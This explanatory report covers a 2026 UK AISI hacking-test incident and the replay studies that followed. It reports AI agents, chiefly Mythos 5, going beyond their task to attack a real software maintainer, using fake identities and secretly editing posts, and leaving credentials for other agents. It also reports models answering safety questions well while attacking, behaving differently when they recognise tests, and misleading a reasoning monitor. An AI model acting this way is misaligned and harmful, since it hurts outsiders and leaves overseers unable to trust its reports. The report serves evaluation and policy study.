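In late July, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks for measuring hacking skill. An agent had to find a protected piece of data on the network, so the natural score is whether it succeeded. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

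In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

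The score would not have shown any of this. An agent that attacked a stranger would have passed if the attack got it the data, and otherwise would have looked like any other failure. UK AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions.

The transcripts also showed that when somebody challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. These edits did not appear in the public traces of the attack and could have misled later visitors to the project's page.

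Reading several transcripts together also showed that the Mythos 5 runs in UK AISI's cyber test were not independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent deliberately left its account details in public so that other agents doing the same exercise could use them, and UK AISI confirms that later agents did. The 21% may partly reflect agents copying or helping one another, so it is a poor estimate of how often an agent would take unsanctioned actions alone.

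The institute's own process also had faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or was watching the runs live. UK AISI also says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

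### Replaying the attack with different evidence

The agent had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have attacked a real person because it mistakenly believed that person was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for UK AISI by replaying the incident with different evidence.

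An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because it can hold only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

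With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25.

In other trials, researchers stopped Mythos 5 and asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it began to say more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 could therefore have done well on a safety test made up of such questions, and then attacked when it had a task to finish. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models with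 a clear gap.

These replays can't show how common such attacks are, because they all start from one run that had already gone badly wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore wrote 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model has failed several times to break into its permitted target and could try to get in by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
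|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
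| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but in the transcripts Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that practical obstacles stood in its way. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might get around those obstacles. The transcripts also show that the 8% for Opus 4.8 could be too low, because the model reached its context limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

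### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's models appear to have improved, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time, and newer Claude models gave that answer much more often.

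If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. A safe model and an unsafe one that recognises tests would both pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training rather than from recognising the test.

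As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacked when it recognised a test. It would have to recognise the test in more than 99% of runs for its attack rate to be 0.3% rather than 60%. An evaluator could look at the runs in which it expressed no suspicion. If there were 60 of these among the 300, a model as willing as Mythos 5 would be expected to attack in about 36 of them, but Mythos 5.1 attacked in only one of all 300 runs. That would be good evidence of a real improvement, unless the model also recognised the test in those 60 runs and didn't write it down. Anthropic's June card reports that Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognised a test.

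A model that recognizes a test can also score worse, because it may attack if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. The results were in fact fabricated, so Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real network. The attacks still broke the limits of its assigned task.

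Evaluators can't discount bad behaviour just because the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Models also produce such descriptions when the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76%, or about one case in 130, for how often this happens in real work inside the company. In the July incident, the agent's reasoning included "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the project, but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

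The problem appeared before Mythos 5, in Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. It did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as those about resisting shutdown. The institute argues that oversight should depend less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

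Changing the scenario can also change the result greatly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. UK AISI's figures for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Both tests suggest an improvement, but their estimates of the remaining danger differ widely.

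### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

A frontier model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This is some of the most useful process evidence available. Järviniemi and colleagues say that without it they could not have understood the incident at all. But the model writes the chain of thought itself, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its actions.

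Replays can test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If so, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks, but it did not in UK AISI's 25 replays with all 16 additions. Anthropic had similar results when it replayed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

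Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in another of Anthropic's incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised an attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often, so its stated reason seems to have influenced its behaviour. An evaluator who read only the two models' reasoning could not have told which explanation to believe.

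Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, and the researchers regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning. It is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was human, and clearly invalid arguments are harder to find for a true conclusion.

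Anthropic found the same bias with a different method. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the original had been during its task.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Depending on the model, it mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went on attacking. In the other runs, an evaluator checking the reasoning for concern about such harm would have found none.

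A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on its three main incidents. The software caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the software to conclude that no harm was being done. Anthropic made the same mistake in July, when it said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

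If a company rewards a model during training for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what it does. Companies try to prevent this by hiding the reasoning from the program that assigns rewards, but Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the program see the reasoning in about 8% of one stage of Mythos Preview's training. Unless a company discloses such an error, an outsider would need access to training records to discover it.

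The record of actions is more reliable if separate software keeps it, as with the automatic logs of AI scientists. An evaluator can compare that record with the model's stated reasons, then replay the test with changed evidence to see which reasons affect the model's actions.

### What companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

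The companies scored especially low on assurance processes, such as safety cases, which provide positive evidence that a model is safe if other protections are not enough. OpenAI scored 30% and the other companies between 0% and 22%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many commitments were also too vague to check, using phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

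These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company could do more or less than it promises. Aviation has also had decades to develop its standards. The scores are weak evidence of how any particular model will behave. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but its Mythos 5 was the model that attacked most often in UK AISI's tests.

Two laws give the frameworks some force. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, including a duty to report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. In California, SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less in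 their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Proposals for outside checks

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting. As they use the terms, an audit checks the results, while assurance also examines the process that produced them and can take place throughout development. Their method has four tools: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each person, a scale for rating both the process and its results, and a template for the final report.

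The researchers tried the method on a company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and also interviewed six experts. They describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to better results. Neither system was a frontier model, but the method would also apply to one. An assessor could have asked Anthropic's staff which situations their audit of Mythos 5 left out. Anthropic has since said it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A list of scores would not have revealed that gap, but an assessor who knew how such exercises go wrong might have found it by asking.

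*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council, puts more weight on outcomes. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers cannot tell a careful AI company from one that only sounds careful, so the market does not reward care. They propose that independent bodies certify AI systems on their effects in actual use, including their benefits. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

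This kind of certification would suit a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, which produces thousands of measurable results. It is less suitable for rare and severe failures because collecting enough data takes a long time, as it does when testing whether self-driving cars prevent deaths. Frontier models also change too quickly. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 by early September, three months after Mythos 5 was released, so a year's record would mostly cover models that customers no longer use.

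Some of the strongest proposals for access come from Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlines five principles for frontier AI legislation. Three concern evidence and would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept evaluators embedded in their laboratories. The other two would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's.

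With such access, evaluators could answer questions that outsiders cannot. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this. Anthropic examined its own training data and found no single root cause. An evaluator inside the company could check that search and see the tests that the company ran but left out of its system card.

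### Cost, secrecy, capture and box-ticking

Reading records takes a lot of work. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken one person more than 75 working years at one transcript a minute. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, so automated reading is not fully reliable. Instead of reading everything, people can check a random sample of the transcripts the software cleared and plant known attacks to see how many it finds. A regulator could also limit the burden on small companies by matching the checks to the risk, as the FDA's draft does for drug models.

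Companies worry more about what the checks would expose. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a firm that documents its model's weaknesses gives competitors and anyone who wants to sue a guide to them. A rival that says little avoids this risk. Requiring every firm to document weaknesses would remove much of the disadvantage, which is an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure. Evaluators can also see more than the public does. For the October investigation, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which is investigating the company's own four incidents, allows staff to share confidential information.

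Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race that he wanted to slow. If the leading company writes the rules, they may favor it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but it would be safer if governments decided who the evaluators are, what they may see and what they may publish.

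Much of this currently depends on the companies. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without first giving it to the institute, which it had never done before. The institute later included Mythos 5.1 in its investigation, after the model was already in use. An evaluator who could lose access by publishing unfavorable results has a reason to soften them, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

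The last objection is that companies will meet only the letter of any standard. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a minimum standard can become the most that companies do, and the vague wording of many safety frameworks seems to let a company comply without committing itself to much. Fixed tests have the same weakness. Anthropic has now added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, which is a sensible response to the incidents, but future models may learn to recognise such exercises. Evaluators with access to a laboratory could write a new exercise for each model, keep it from the company until the day of the test, and read the transcripts as well as the score.
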